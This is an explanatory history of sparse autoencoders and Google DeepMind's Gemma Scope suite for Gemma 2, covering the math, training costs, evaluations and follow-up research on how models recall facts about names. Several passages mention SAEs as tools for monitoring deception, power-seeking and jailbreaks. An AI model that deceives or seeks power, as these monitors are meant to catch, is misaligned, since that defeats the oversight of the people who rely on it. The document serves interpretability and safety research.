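# Gemma Scope and the Rise and Deprioritization of Sparse Autoencoders

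## What sparse autoencoders do and why researchers wanted them, to mid-2024

Gemma Scope is a free collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind released in July 2024 for Gemma 2, its family of open language models. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that takes the numbers inside a larger network and rewrites them as a sum of a few patterns from a long learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers, hoped that each pattern would stand for something a person could name, such as a language, a legal citation or a lie. In March 2025, the DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope reported that SAEs had performed worse than simpler methods on a task it cared about, and it shifted its effort to other work. It still published a larger suite in December 2025. This history raises the questions of whether SAEs do what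 researchers wanted and how far a company that releases research tools also sets the direction of other people's research.

### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. The list the model computes for a token at a given layer is an activation, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer reads from a running activation for the token, called the residual stream, and adds its output back. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, whose simple units, called neurons, work on one token at a time.

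Reading activations neuron by neuron works for some image models, where certain neurons respond only to curves, but it mostly fails in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so a researcher learns very little from knowing that such a neuron is on.

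In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out an explanation that most later SAE research assumes. Suppose a model represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in activation space. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A model can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, and the superposition hypothesis holds that models do this. The drawback is interference, in which the presence of one feature makes others that point partly the same way appear slightly present too. Interference is a smaller problem if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind's announcement of the suite, gives the example of a model that will draw on relativity for a question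 about Einstein and on eggs for a text about omelettes, but rarely on both.

To show the effect, Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present all the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The data were synthetic, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

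### How the autoencoder works

An SAE is an attempt to undo superposition after a model has finished training. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x, with n entries, into a much longer list f(x):

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, b_enc a list of learned offsets, and σ an activation function that sets negative or small values to zero. Each entry of f(x) is a latent, which is either off (zero) or on with some strength. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents:

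x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the SAE's dictionary, with one direction for each latent. The rebuilt activation x̂ is the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its latent's strength, plus a fixed offset. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to make the following quantity small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f(x))

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures the gap between the original activation and the rebuilt one. S is a penalty on lists that are not sparse, and λ sets its weight. In the SAEs of 2023, σ was the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged, and S was the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' strengths. L1 stands in for L0, the average number of latents active per token and the usual measure of sparsity. Because L1 penalizes the strength of latents as well as their number,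 it also weakens useful latents. Later designs, including the JumpReLU SAEs in Gemma Scope, better separate the number of active latents from their strength.

SAEs are trained without labels, so people guess what a latent means afterwards from the texts on which it fires. *Gemma Scope*, the technical report on the suite (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), uses the word "latent" to distinguish the entries of a learned dictionary from the features that the language model may really have. Earlier papers call both "features", which makes it easy to assume that the SAE has found the model's real features.

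An example small enough to work out by hand shows how sparsity helps. The inputs lie in a plane, so n = 2, and the dictionary has three directions, d1, d2 and d3. Each has length 1 and they are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. The encoder is the transpose of the decoder, with ReLU and zero offsets, so each latent measures how far the input points along its own direction.

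When the input is 2·d1, the three readings are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the latents are (2, 0, 0) and the decoder returns 2·d1 exactly, with one active latent. Without ReLU, the two negative readings, which are pure interference, would stay in the sum and the decoder would return 3·d1. The sparsity penalty also favors the sparse list over others that rebuild the same input. Since the three directions add up to zero, (3, 1, 1) and (12, 10, 10) also rebuild 2·d1, but their L1 penalties are 5 and 32, compared with 2 for (2, 0, 0).

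When the input is d1 + d2, representing two features present together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the latents are (0.5, 0.5, 0). The right latents fire, but each feature cancels half of the other's reading, so the decoder returns an arrow that points the right way at half the proper length. Training the encoder separately from the decoder does not fix this. To read d1 correctly when d2 is also present, a latent must give d2 a reading of zero, and to do the same when d3 is present, it must give d3 a reading of zero. But the three directions sum to zero, so a latent that meets both conditions also gives d1 a reading of zero.

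How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. If each of the three is present independently on one token in a hundred, two or more appear together on about 1 percent of the tokens that have any. If each is present half the time, the figure is 57 percent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, describes the same tradeoff in trained toy models, where a nonlinear decoder suppresses small, rare interference but also shrinks the values it should preserve.

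Researchers use other tools for some of the same purposes as SAEs. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled activations, such as those from harmful and harmless requests, to detect a property chosen in advance. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or removing one. The direction can come from an SAE's dictionary or from another source. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing the activation it receives, so researchers can use its latents to trace the layer's computation.

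### What researchers hoped to get

The largest hope was to list every feature in a model. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be able to say that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. They thought it unclear how anyone could support such a claim, since it covers everything the model can compute, and the most promising path they saw was to enumerate all of the model's features. A researcher could then use the list to show that certain kinds of mechanism are absent. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) calls this "enumerative safety" and describes it as an ambitious dream of explaining the model's computations in terms of all its features and using that explanation to guarantee against dangerous behaviour.

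Researchers also hoped that SAEs might reveal problems nobody had thought to look for, which Elhage and colleagues called "unknown unknowns". A researcher must already suspect deception to train a probe for it, but can train an SAE without choosing a concept in advance. There was some precedent for unplanned finds. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs for discovery, recounts that early SAEs applied directly to images found interpretable features such as edges.

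Researchers also wanted sparse autoencoders for practical safety checks. Bricken and colleagues expected a good dictionary to let people monitor a network for a particular feature, change its behaviour predictably, and show that the network had used a given property of the data to produce an output. Lieberum and colleagues mention detecting and fixing hallucinations, debugging unexpected behaviour, and preventing deception by autonomous AI agents.

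These hopes differ in how complete a dictionary they require. A single missing feature would invalidate a guarantee. Discovery can succeed with a partial dictionary if it includes something important. Monitoring for a known danger needs only one or a few reliable latents, but a probe is an easier alternative there, since anyone who knows what to look for can collect examples and train one.

### The first results, 2023

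Elhage and colleagues listed SAE-like methods as one of several ways to address superposition. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge then tried SAEs on a one-layer transformer, and Bricken and colleagues credit those three researchers with singling out the approach. Two fuller papers followed in the autumn of 2023.

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, small open models whose residual streams have 512 and 1,024 entries. They tied the encoder to the decoder, as in the example above. A training run took less than an hour on one graphics processor. To evaluate thousands of latents without inspecting each by hand, they used an automated procedure from OpenAI. GPT-4 is given texts on which a latent fires and writes a description, which GPT-3.5 then uses to predict the latent's activity on other texts. The correlation between the predicted and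 actual activity is the latent's auto-interpretation score.

By this measure, the latents scored higher than the residual stream's own dimensions, random directions, and the directions found by principal and independent component analysis. Their lead was large in the early layers, but by layer 4 they did only about as well as independent component analysis, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. The scores were also modest in absolute terms. Of the first five latents in one layer, the best scored 0.57, and one that GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

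A causal test was more encouraging. The model had to complete sentences like "Alice gave a snack to ...", and Cunningham and colleagues overwrote some of its latents with values from a sentence with a different name. They needed to edit fewer latents than principal components to shift the prediction. This is evidence that the dictionary picks out parts the model uses, at least on one simple, well-studied task.

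Bricken and colleagues, at the AI developer Anthropic, studied a smaller model in more detail, a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, and closely examined one with 4,096 entries. One of its latents fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98 percent of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron does anything similar. When the researchers held latents like this one at a high value, a form of steering, the model produced text that matched their interpretations of those latents.

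They had picked such cases because they were easy to analyse, so they also drew a random sample. One author scored 162 latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron got 0, meaning that he could not form any hypothesis about it. He scored the latents in slices by strength of activation, and their median was 12, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. As a control, the team trained an SAE on a copy of the model with its weights shuffled. Apart from latents for single tokens, they could make little sense of the result, which suggests that the structure in the real dictionary comes from what the model had learned and not just from patterns in the text.

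The same two papers also give reasons to doubt that SAEs could produce a complete list of features. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. Bricken and colleagues recovered 79 percent of the layer's contribution to prediction with the dictionary they studied and 94.5 percent with a much larger one, but they expected each further gain to require more and more latents. The latents also changed with the size of the dictionary. One latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, became three in the dictionary of 4,096 latents and many more in one of 16,384. Bricken and colleagues conceded that on some theories of superposition there may be no correct number of features to find. If so, finding all the features is not a well-defined goal,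 and a larger dictionary might add detail without ever being complete.

### Larger models, and what outsiders could use

The other open question was whether SAEs could scale. Bricken and colleagues estimated that an SAE with a hundredfold expansion, on a layer 10,000 neurons wide, would have about 20 billion parameters, and that training it might take more compute than training the model under study. They were still optimistic, because much of the remaining difficulty now looked like engineering, and large AI companies have experience with that.

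On 21 May 2024, Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. ckodser's summary of the paper gives the dictionary sizes as 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, all for the residual stream at the model's middle layer. Willison, in a note on the paper, highlights latents for empathy, sycophantic praise and sarcastic praise. Others concerned security holes in code, bias, deception and power-seeking, according to the paper's abstract as reproduced on a wiki page. The abstract also includes a warning against reading much into the existence of these latents, since a model can know about lies without lying. A safety check based on a latent that fires on stories about liars would raise an alarm every time a user asked for such a story.

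OpenAI followed in June with *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, in which Gao and colleagues applied SAEs to GPT-4. Their TopK design keeps the K strongest latents for each token and sets the others to zero, which fixes the sparsity directly and removes the need for an L1 penalty.

Meanwhile, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had published its first progress update, a collection of findings it did not yet consider ready for a paper. The team's two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them; neither was a safety application. The scientific results were mixed. The team used SAEs to decompose steering vectors from earlier work and found the vectors highly interpretable. It could sometimes build better steering vectors from SAE latents, but struggled to in other cases. It thought automated interpretation was useful but prone to systematic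 bias.

Researchers outside these companies had little to work with. Cunningham and colleagues had published their code. Neel Nanda, a researcher outside Anthropic who later co-authored Gemma Scope, had replicated the core results of *Towards Monosemanticity* on an open one-layer model and put two trained SAEs online, with a tutorial and some training code that he called very rough. Anthropic let anyone browse the latents of its one-layer model. But nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI could download Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4 and run experiments on their internals, and Lieberum and colleagues complain that the work on modern models had mostly covered the residual stream at a single layer. To follow a computation from layer to layer, an academic group would have had to train SAEs at every layer of a capable open model, which would have cost much more than using a probe or a steering vector.

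## What DeepMind released in July 2024

On 31 July 2024, Google DeepMind published trained SAEs for every layer of two open models, so outside researchers could use them instead of training their own. Lieberum and colleagues count more than 400 SAEs in the main release and more than 30 million latents, though many of the latents probably overlap.

### What the suite contains

Gemma 2 comes in three sizes, with roughly 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Hugging Face, which hosts the files, gives the smallest model's size as 2.6 billion in its post *Google releases Gemma 2 2B, ShieldGemma and Gemma Scope*. DeepMind covered the two smaller models in full. In each layer, the team trained SAEs at three sites: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after both have added to it. At every site it used two dictionary sizes, or widths. Gemma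 2 2B has 26 layers and Gemma 2 9B has 42, so this gives 156 SAEs for the first and 252 for the second, or 408 in all. The team also released several versions of each SAE with different levels of sparsity, which brings the total to more than 2,000.

| Model | Sites and layers | Widths (K = thousand latents) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | All three sites, all 26 layers | 16K and 65K |
| Gemma 2 2B | Residual stream, layer 12 | Every doubling from 16K to 1 million |
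| Gemma 2 2B | Residual stream, layers 5 and 19 | 1 million |
| Gemma 2 9B | All three sites, all 42 layers | 16K and 131K |
| Gemma 2 9B | Residual stream, layer 20 | Every doubling from 16K to 1 million |
| Gemma 2 9B | Residual stream, layers 9 and 31 | 1 million |
| Gemma 2 27B | Residual stream, layers 10, 22 and 34 | 131K |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | Residual stream, layers 9, 20 and 31 | 16K and 131K |

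The SAEs of different widths at a single layer let researchers study feature splitting, in which one latent in a small dictionary splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, as the base64 latent did in Anthropic's work. Most of the SAEs are for base models, which only continue text. The few for the chat version let researchers compare a model before and after it is trained to follow instructions. The suite also includes one set of transcoders, for the MLPs of Gemma 2 2B. *Gemma Scope 2*, released in December 2025, was DeepMind's first set of tools for a whole model family.

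DeepMind released the SAEs under the CC-BY-4.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including commercially, as long as they give credit. The Gemma 2 models have a separate custom licence. The team also published a tutorial and Mishax, the code library it had used to connect its own interpretability tools to the Gemma models.

People who do not program could use Neuronpedia, a website by Johnny Lin and Joseph Bloom for browsing SAE latents. Each latent has a dashboard that shows texts on which it fires. In the announcement, Lieberum and colleagues show this display for a latent that fires on "hot" in "hot cakes", "Croesus" in "rich like Croesus" and "nail" in "hit the nail on the head", so it apparently has to do with idioms. Neuronpedia also hosted an interactive demo in which Lieberum and colleagues use Gemma 2 2B to introduce newcomers to interpretability.

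### JumpReLU

The SAEs in the suite use JumpReLU, a design the same team described shortly before the release. Useful latents lose strength under ReLU with an L1 penalty, and JumpReLU is meant to prevent this.

Suppose a latent's reading is 3 when its feature is present and between −0.5 and 0.5 when it is absent. ReLU lets every positive reading through, so the latent often fires weakly on text without the feature. Training can prevent this by lowering the latent's offset by 0.5, but the reading when the feature is present then falls from 3 to 2.5. The L1 penalty lowers it further. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) calls this systematic underestimation "shrinkage".

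The remedy that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, propose is to give each latent its own threshold θ, which the SAE learns during training:

JumpReLU_θ(z) = z if z is above θ, and 0 otherwise

With a threshold of 0.6, the false alarms in the example disappear and the genuine reading stays at 3. The penalty changes too:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · ‖f(x)‖₀

The last term counts the active latents, so each one adds λ to the loss whether it is weak or strong. Unlike the L1 penalty, this count does not change when the latents are rescaled. Under L1, an SAE can halve the values of all its latents and double the length of its dictionary directions, which halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents. SAE developers usually prevent this by fixing the length of the directions.

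The threshold θ is hard to learn by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. For each parameter, the training program calculates how a tiny change would affect the loss, then moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. If the threshold is 0.6 and the latent's reading on a token is 3, raising θ to 0.61 leaves the latent on with a strength of 3, so neither term of the loss changes and the gradient is zero. The gradient is also zero for a reading of 0.2, because the latent stays off. The loss changes only when the threshold crosses the reading, and there it jumps, so ordinary gradients would never move any threshold.

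The way out is to look at the average loss over many tokens. Some readings will lie just above 0.6, and a slightly higher threshold would switch the latent off on those tokens. As the threshold rises, it passes more and more of them, so the average changes smoothly even though the loss on each token jumps. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the gradient of this average, which one can write as

d(average loss)/dθ = (R − λ) · p(θ)

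Here p(θ) measures how densely the readings lie at the threshold, and R is the average amount by which the squared reconstruction error would grow if the latent were off on those borderline tokens. If R is 0.0004 and λ is 0.0006, turning the latent on there adds more to the sparsity penalty than it removes from the error, so the gradient is negative and training raises the threshold. If R is larger than λ, training lowers the threshold.

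Hardly any token has a reading exactly at the threshold, so the program uses a straight-through estimator, which estimates the gradient from tokens whose readings fall in a narrow window around the threshold. The program uses the real jump when it runs the SAE forwards. When it works backwards to calculate gradients, it replaces the slope of the jump with an artificial one that is non-zero only inside the window. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove that averaging these artificial gradients over a batch of tokens gives a standard statistical estimate of the formula above. A very narrow window makes the estimate noisy because it contains too few tokens, while a wide one biases the estimate by including tokens whose readings are not close to the threshold.

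In this scheme, the sparsity penalty affects only the thresholds, and the encoder and decoder weights are trained only to reconstruct the activation. Anthropic's researchers later adopted JumpReLU, but they let the artificial gradient train all the parameters and used a different sparsity penalty. They described these changes in the Transformer Circuits Thread, their series of interpretability papers.

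*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) points out that OpenAI's TopK design also avoids shrinkage, since it has no L1 penalty. TopK also fixes the sparsity from the start. With JumpReLU, researchers normally have to try several values of λ to get the L0 they want, although Rajamanoharan and colleagues also describe a version that targets a given L0. The disadvantage of TopK is that every token gets the same number of latents, whether it is a comma or the crucial word in an argument. A reader's comment on *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, the post in which the team invited researchers to try the SAEs before the release, calls this one of the biggest flaws of TopK. JumpReLU lets the number vary, and it takes less compute to train because it avoids sorting the latents. *Llama Scope* (2024), a later suite of SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B,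 still follows OpenAI's TopK approach.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the designs by training SAEs with 131K latents at three layers of Gemma 2 9B. At equal sparsity, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK, and often slightly better. It consistently beat Gated SAEs, an earlier design from the same team that also separates detecting a feature from estimating its strength. The team calls JumpReLU a "mild improvement" over prevailing methods. The announcement says that JumpReLU significantly reduces error compared with the original ReLU design, which *Jumping Ahead* does not test. Gao and colleagues did test that design against TopK and found TopK better, by a margin that grew with dictionary size.

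JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both produce more latents that fire on over 10 percent of tokens than Gated SAEs do, and people find such latents harder to interpret. They make up less than 0.06 percent of all latents, or at most 78 in a dictionary of 131K. However, in an SAE with fewer than 100 latents active on an average token, 78 latents that each fire on at least a tenth of tokens would account for about eight of the active ones. They could therefore be a noticeable share of what a researcher sees when looking at a single word.

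### What it cost

Lieberum and colleagues used over 20 percent as much compute to train Gemma Scope as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 large language model. In the announcement, they also gave the figure as about 15 percent of Gemma 2 9B's training compute, excluding compute for the larger model whose outputs Gemma 2 9B learned to imitate.

Training a single SAE is much less demanding. In the team's example, a 131K-latent SAE processes one batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, an older generation of Google's AI processors. The 8 billion tokens used to train an SAE of this size make about 2 million batches, which take roughly a day. A university group with good equipment could manage that. But Gemma 2 9B has 126 combinations of layer and site, and the suite has about five sparsity levels for each. At the same speed, training the 131K-latent SAEs for this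 one model would take the same eight chips nearly two years. The suite's 16K-latent SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens each, those with a million latents on 16 billion, and all others on 8 billion.

Storage was an obstacle of its own. An activation in the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 entries, and the team saved each entry as a 32-bit number, which takes 4 bytes. For one site in one layer, this gives

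8,000,000,000 tokens × 3,584 numbers × 4 bytes ≈ 115 trillion bytes

or about 104 tebibytes, in line with the 100 that Lieberum and colleagues report. All 126 sites in the 9B model need about 12 pebibytes at that rate (a pebibyte is 1,024 tebibytes), and the 2B model raises the figure to 17. With the longer training runs, the 27B model and some spare data, the total came to about 20 pebibytes, enough to fill more than 22,000 one-terabyte drives.

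Storing so much data saved money because the team trained many SAEs on the same activations and would otherwise have had to run the language model again each time. The team calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. The drives must also be fast, since training one SAE on the 9B model without delays requires reading more than a gibibyte per second. Lieberum and colleagues recommend that groups short of disk space generate activations during training instead. Such a group has to rerun the language model for every new setting it tries, unless it knows the right settings from the start. Lieberum and colleagues say research outside industry had been less ambitious because of the cost of SAEs.

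### What the team measured

The main test replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much the model's prediction error increased, as Cunningham and colleagues had done with Pythia-70M. Lieberum and colleagues call this increase "delta loss". They plotted it against L0, because an SAE can always reconstruct better by using more latents. They also measured how much of the variation in the activations the SAE failed to reproduce.

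The two measures sometimes give different results. SAEs on the residual stream left about as much variation unexplained as those on the attention and MLP outputs, but they did more damage to the model's predictions. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this is because the residual stream carries everything the earlier layers have computed to the later ones, whereas each attention or MLP output adds only a little to it. A modest error in the residual stream can therefore do more harm than a large error in a single attention or MLP output.

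Reconstruction quality also varied with the kind of text. Of the kinds the team tried, the SAEs did best on mathematics exercises, perhaps because these are so formulaic, and worst on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. The team guesses that they did worse there because the training text was mostly English. The SAEs may therefore be weakest for studying how Gemma handles other languages.

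Wider SAEs reconstructed better at the same sparsity, but Lieberum and colleagues caution that the extra latents do not always represent new concepts. They may instead split old concepts more finely or represent frequent combinations of them, since one latent for "red car" is sparser than two for "red" and "car". Whether this makes the dictionary more or less useful was an open question.

SAEs trained on the base model also worked on the chat model, increasing its prediction error only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model's own activations. Researchers could therefore use the full base-model suite for at least some work on chat behaviour. The base-model SAEs explained less of the variation in the chat model's activations, and the team speculates that they miss some chat-specific features that matter little for predicting the next word. Those features could still matter to safety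 researchers. The chat SAEs were an imperfect comparison, because the team trained them on ordinary documents wrapped in the chat format, not on real conversations.

At equal sparsity, the transcoders harmed the model's predictions more than SAEs on the MLP output did, although earlier work on GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model, had found the reverse. Lieberum and colleagues offer several possible explanations, including that transcoders do not scale as well as SAEs and that one of the two teams made an error in its code.

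The technical report's evidence on interpretability comes from two studies in *Jumping Ahead*. In the first, five people looked at texts on which a latent fires, without knowing which SAE design it came from, and judged whether it mostly stands for one thing. Latents from JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs came out about equally interpretable, but with 405 ratings in total, or 135 per design, the study could easily have missed a small difference. The second study computed auto-interpretation scores for 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs, using Gemini Flash, a Google language model, both to explain each latent and to predict its activations from that explanation. Differences between designs were again small. Latents from an SAE with random weights scored much lower, but still above zero on average.

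The random SAE makes the second result more convincing because it shows that the score depends on something that training adds. The test was still easy, because Gemini Flash predicted activity on the same texts it had used to write its descriptions, though it did not see the true values again, and the latent fires on those texts. A description that is too broad can score well on such a test. Gao and colleagues give an example from earlier work at OpenAI, in which a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop" gets a high score for a description that covers every use of "stop".

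Lieberum and colleagues say there is no consensus on how to measure the quality of an SAE or its latents. For example, Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 scores very differently on two measures. By one common measure, which compares the damage done by the SAE with the damage done by setting the activations to zero, the SAE recovers 98.2 percent of the model's performance. But zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor SAE scores well. Gao and colleagues therefore also measured performance by training compute, and found that GPT-4 with the SAE in place predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

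Even a perfect score for sparsity and reconstruction would not show that an SAE is useful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could give every possible activation its own latent. It would reconstruct everything with one latent at a time, but a researcher would learn nothing from it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues say they do not know how well their own interpretability ratings track what makes an SAE useful, and they ask for evaluations on practical tasks such as controlling a model.

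### Why DeepMind released it, and what it asked others to do

Lieberum and colleagues say their main goal is to help the wider safety and interpretability communities understand models and make them safer. They describe SAEs as an immature technique that urgently needs work inside and outside industry, including work on whether the approach is valid at all. In the invitation to early users, the team similarly said it wanted feedback and hoped to make many projects easier.

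In the announcement, the DeepMind team also said it hoped to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research". In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, an overview of their safety team's work, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) said they hoped Gemma 2 would become the usual choice for interpretability research outside the company. They thought it suitable because the models are small enough for academics to work with and large enough to show interesting behaviour. They also listed interpretability among their three "big bets" of the preceding year and a half, and said they had recently concentrated on SAEs.

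Google's product announcement, *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* (Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), is for a broader audience. It presents Gemma Scope, the new Gemma 2 2B and ShieldGemma, a set of classifiers that filter harmful content, as evidence of a commitment to responsible AI, and promises "unprecedented transparency" into how the models make decisions. The announcement is much more confident than the technical report, in which Nanda, Lieberum and their co-authors list what nobody yet knew about SAEs.

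That list, which Neel Nanda wrote, contains 25 open problems in six groups. In two of the groups, he more or less takes SAEs for granted and asks how to understand or improve them. His questions include whether latents in neighbouring layers match up, how much SAEs miss and how much that matters, how they could handle features that a model arranges in a circle, and how far one can compress SAEs before they get noticeably worse.

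Two more groups of projects use SAEs to explain models. One concerns circuits, the chains of components that together carry out a task. Nanda asks what procedure Gemma 2 2B has learned for addition, and whether transcoders can reveal circuits from a model's weights alone, without reference to a particular input. The other group covers older questions, such as what really happens when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, or what additional training changes inside it. A suite covering every layer is most valuable for these projects, and Lieberum and colleagues say they made theirs comprehensive to support circuit analysis.

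The remaining groups are about testing SAEs themselves. Under "red-teaming" (attacking something to find its faults), Nanda asks whether SAEs find the "true" concepts in a model and how well claims about interpretable latents hold up. He also asks whether SAEs combine unrelated features to increase sparsity, as researchers had seen in toy models, and whether models contain features that no direction can represent.

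The last group covers improvements on real-world tasks "compared to fair baselines". Its examples are detecting or fixing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), finding new jailbreaks, comparing SAE steering with ordinary steering vectors, and using SAEs to improve those vectors. The baselines matter because a latent that catches 90 percent of jailbreaks would seem less useful if a probe trained on the same activations caught 95 percent. Lieberum and colleagues tested their SAEs against other SAEs and the unmodified model, but left comparisons with probes to users of the suite.

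## What outside researchers did with the suite, August 2024 to early 2025

The report by Lieberum and colleagues listed open problems that called for outsiders to use the new SAEs and look for their faults. By early 2025, outside researchers had used the suite to study how a language model comes to invent facts about people and films. They had also found that a latent that seems to represent a simple concept can fail to activate when the concept is plainly present, and that dictionaries of different sizes do not converge on one list of features.

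### Tools, courses and a second suite

DeepMind released the SAEs' weights. To use them, a researcher also needs code that runs the language model, reads the activation at the right layer, passes it through the SAE and, in a steering experiment, puts a changed activation back into the model. SAELens, a free library by Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges and David Chanin, provides much of this code and can load published SAEs or train new ones. Its users could look up unfamiliar latents on Neuronpedia.

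Beginners could learn the same tools from ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a training programme in technical AI safety that publishes its exercises online for free. In the unit on SAEs, students use SAELens to load trained dictionaries, including some from Gemma Scope, and inspect the latents on Neuronpedia.

In October 2024, researchers at Fudan University, the Shanghai Innovation Institute and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released *Llama Scope*, a comparable suite for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They trained SAEs at three sites in each of the model's 32 layers and a transcoder for each layer, all at widths of 32K and 128K, for a total of 256 dictionaries. They trained the SAEs with TopK, then converted them to JumpReLU. They hoped to save other groups from training the same SAEs again. Having a second suite also let researchers check whether a result from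 Gemma held for another company's model.

### Names a model can and cannot recall facts about

A chat model asked where an obscure basketball player was born sometimes declines to answer and sometimes makes up a city. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked inside Gemma 2 for the cause of the difference. Javier Ferrando, then at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, and Oscar Balcells Obeso, then at ETH Zürich, had both tested the suite for DeepMind as beta users. They did the study in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors, and wrote the paper with Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of the Gemma Scope team.

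They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked the model for facts about each, such as a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. Then they recorded which latents fired on the last token of each name.

A latent's separation score is the share of known names it fires on minus the share of unknown names it fires on. For a latent that marks unknown names, the subtraction is reversed. A latent that fires on 80 percent of known films and 5 percent of unknown ones scores 0.75 for films. The team wanted latents that work for every kind of name, so it ranked them by their lowest score across players, films, cities and songs. It excluded any latent that fired on more than 2 percent of random tokens.

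The latents that best separated known names from unknown ones were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, a latent for known names fires on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and one for unknown names fires on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The team also tested 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff. The latents for unknown names fired more often on these titles, and the latents for known names fired less often.

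To test whether the latents affected the model's answers or only tracked the distinction, the team also tried steering. It put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, such as a statement that the model has no access to real-time information. When the team added the unknown-name direction to the model's activations, the model refused almost every time. Refusals fell sharply when the team altered the weights so that no layer could write in that direction. The known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it turned a refusal into an invented answer about a made-up player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B, which the team tested with the SAEs from Shanghai.

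The interventions were large, about twice the length of the activation, and their effects depended on strength. In one series of trials, the unsteered model gave a birthplace for a player called Leo Barnhorst. At moderate strengths it refused, and at the highest it started writing about a soccer player called Leo Barnhart.

Ferrando and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention heads, which copy information between tokens. When the model answers a question about a player, certain heads carry facts from the player's name to the end of the prompt. These heads gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-name latent reduced that weight even for known names, so less information about the player could reach the answer.

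The SAEs were trained on the base model, yet their directions changed refusals, which Gemma's developers had encouraged in later chat training. The team concluded that chat training had probably reused an existing signal. Gemma Scope has no SAEs for the 2B chat model, so the team had little choice about which ones to use. To look for signs of a coming mistake, it used an SAE that Bloom had trained for the chat version of the first-generation Gemma 2B. One latent in that SAE fires on phrases like "His condition was not disclosed". As a detector of wrong answers, this latent had an AUROC of 73, where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100.

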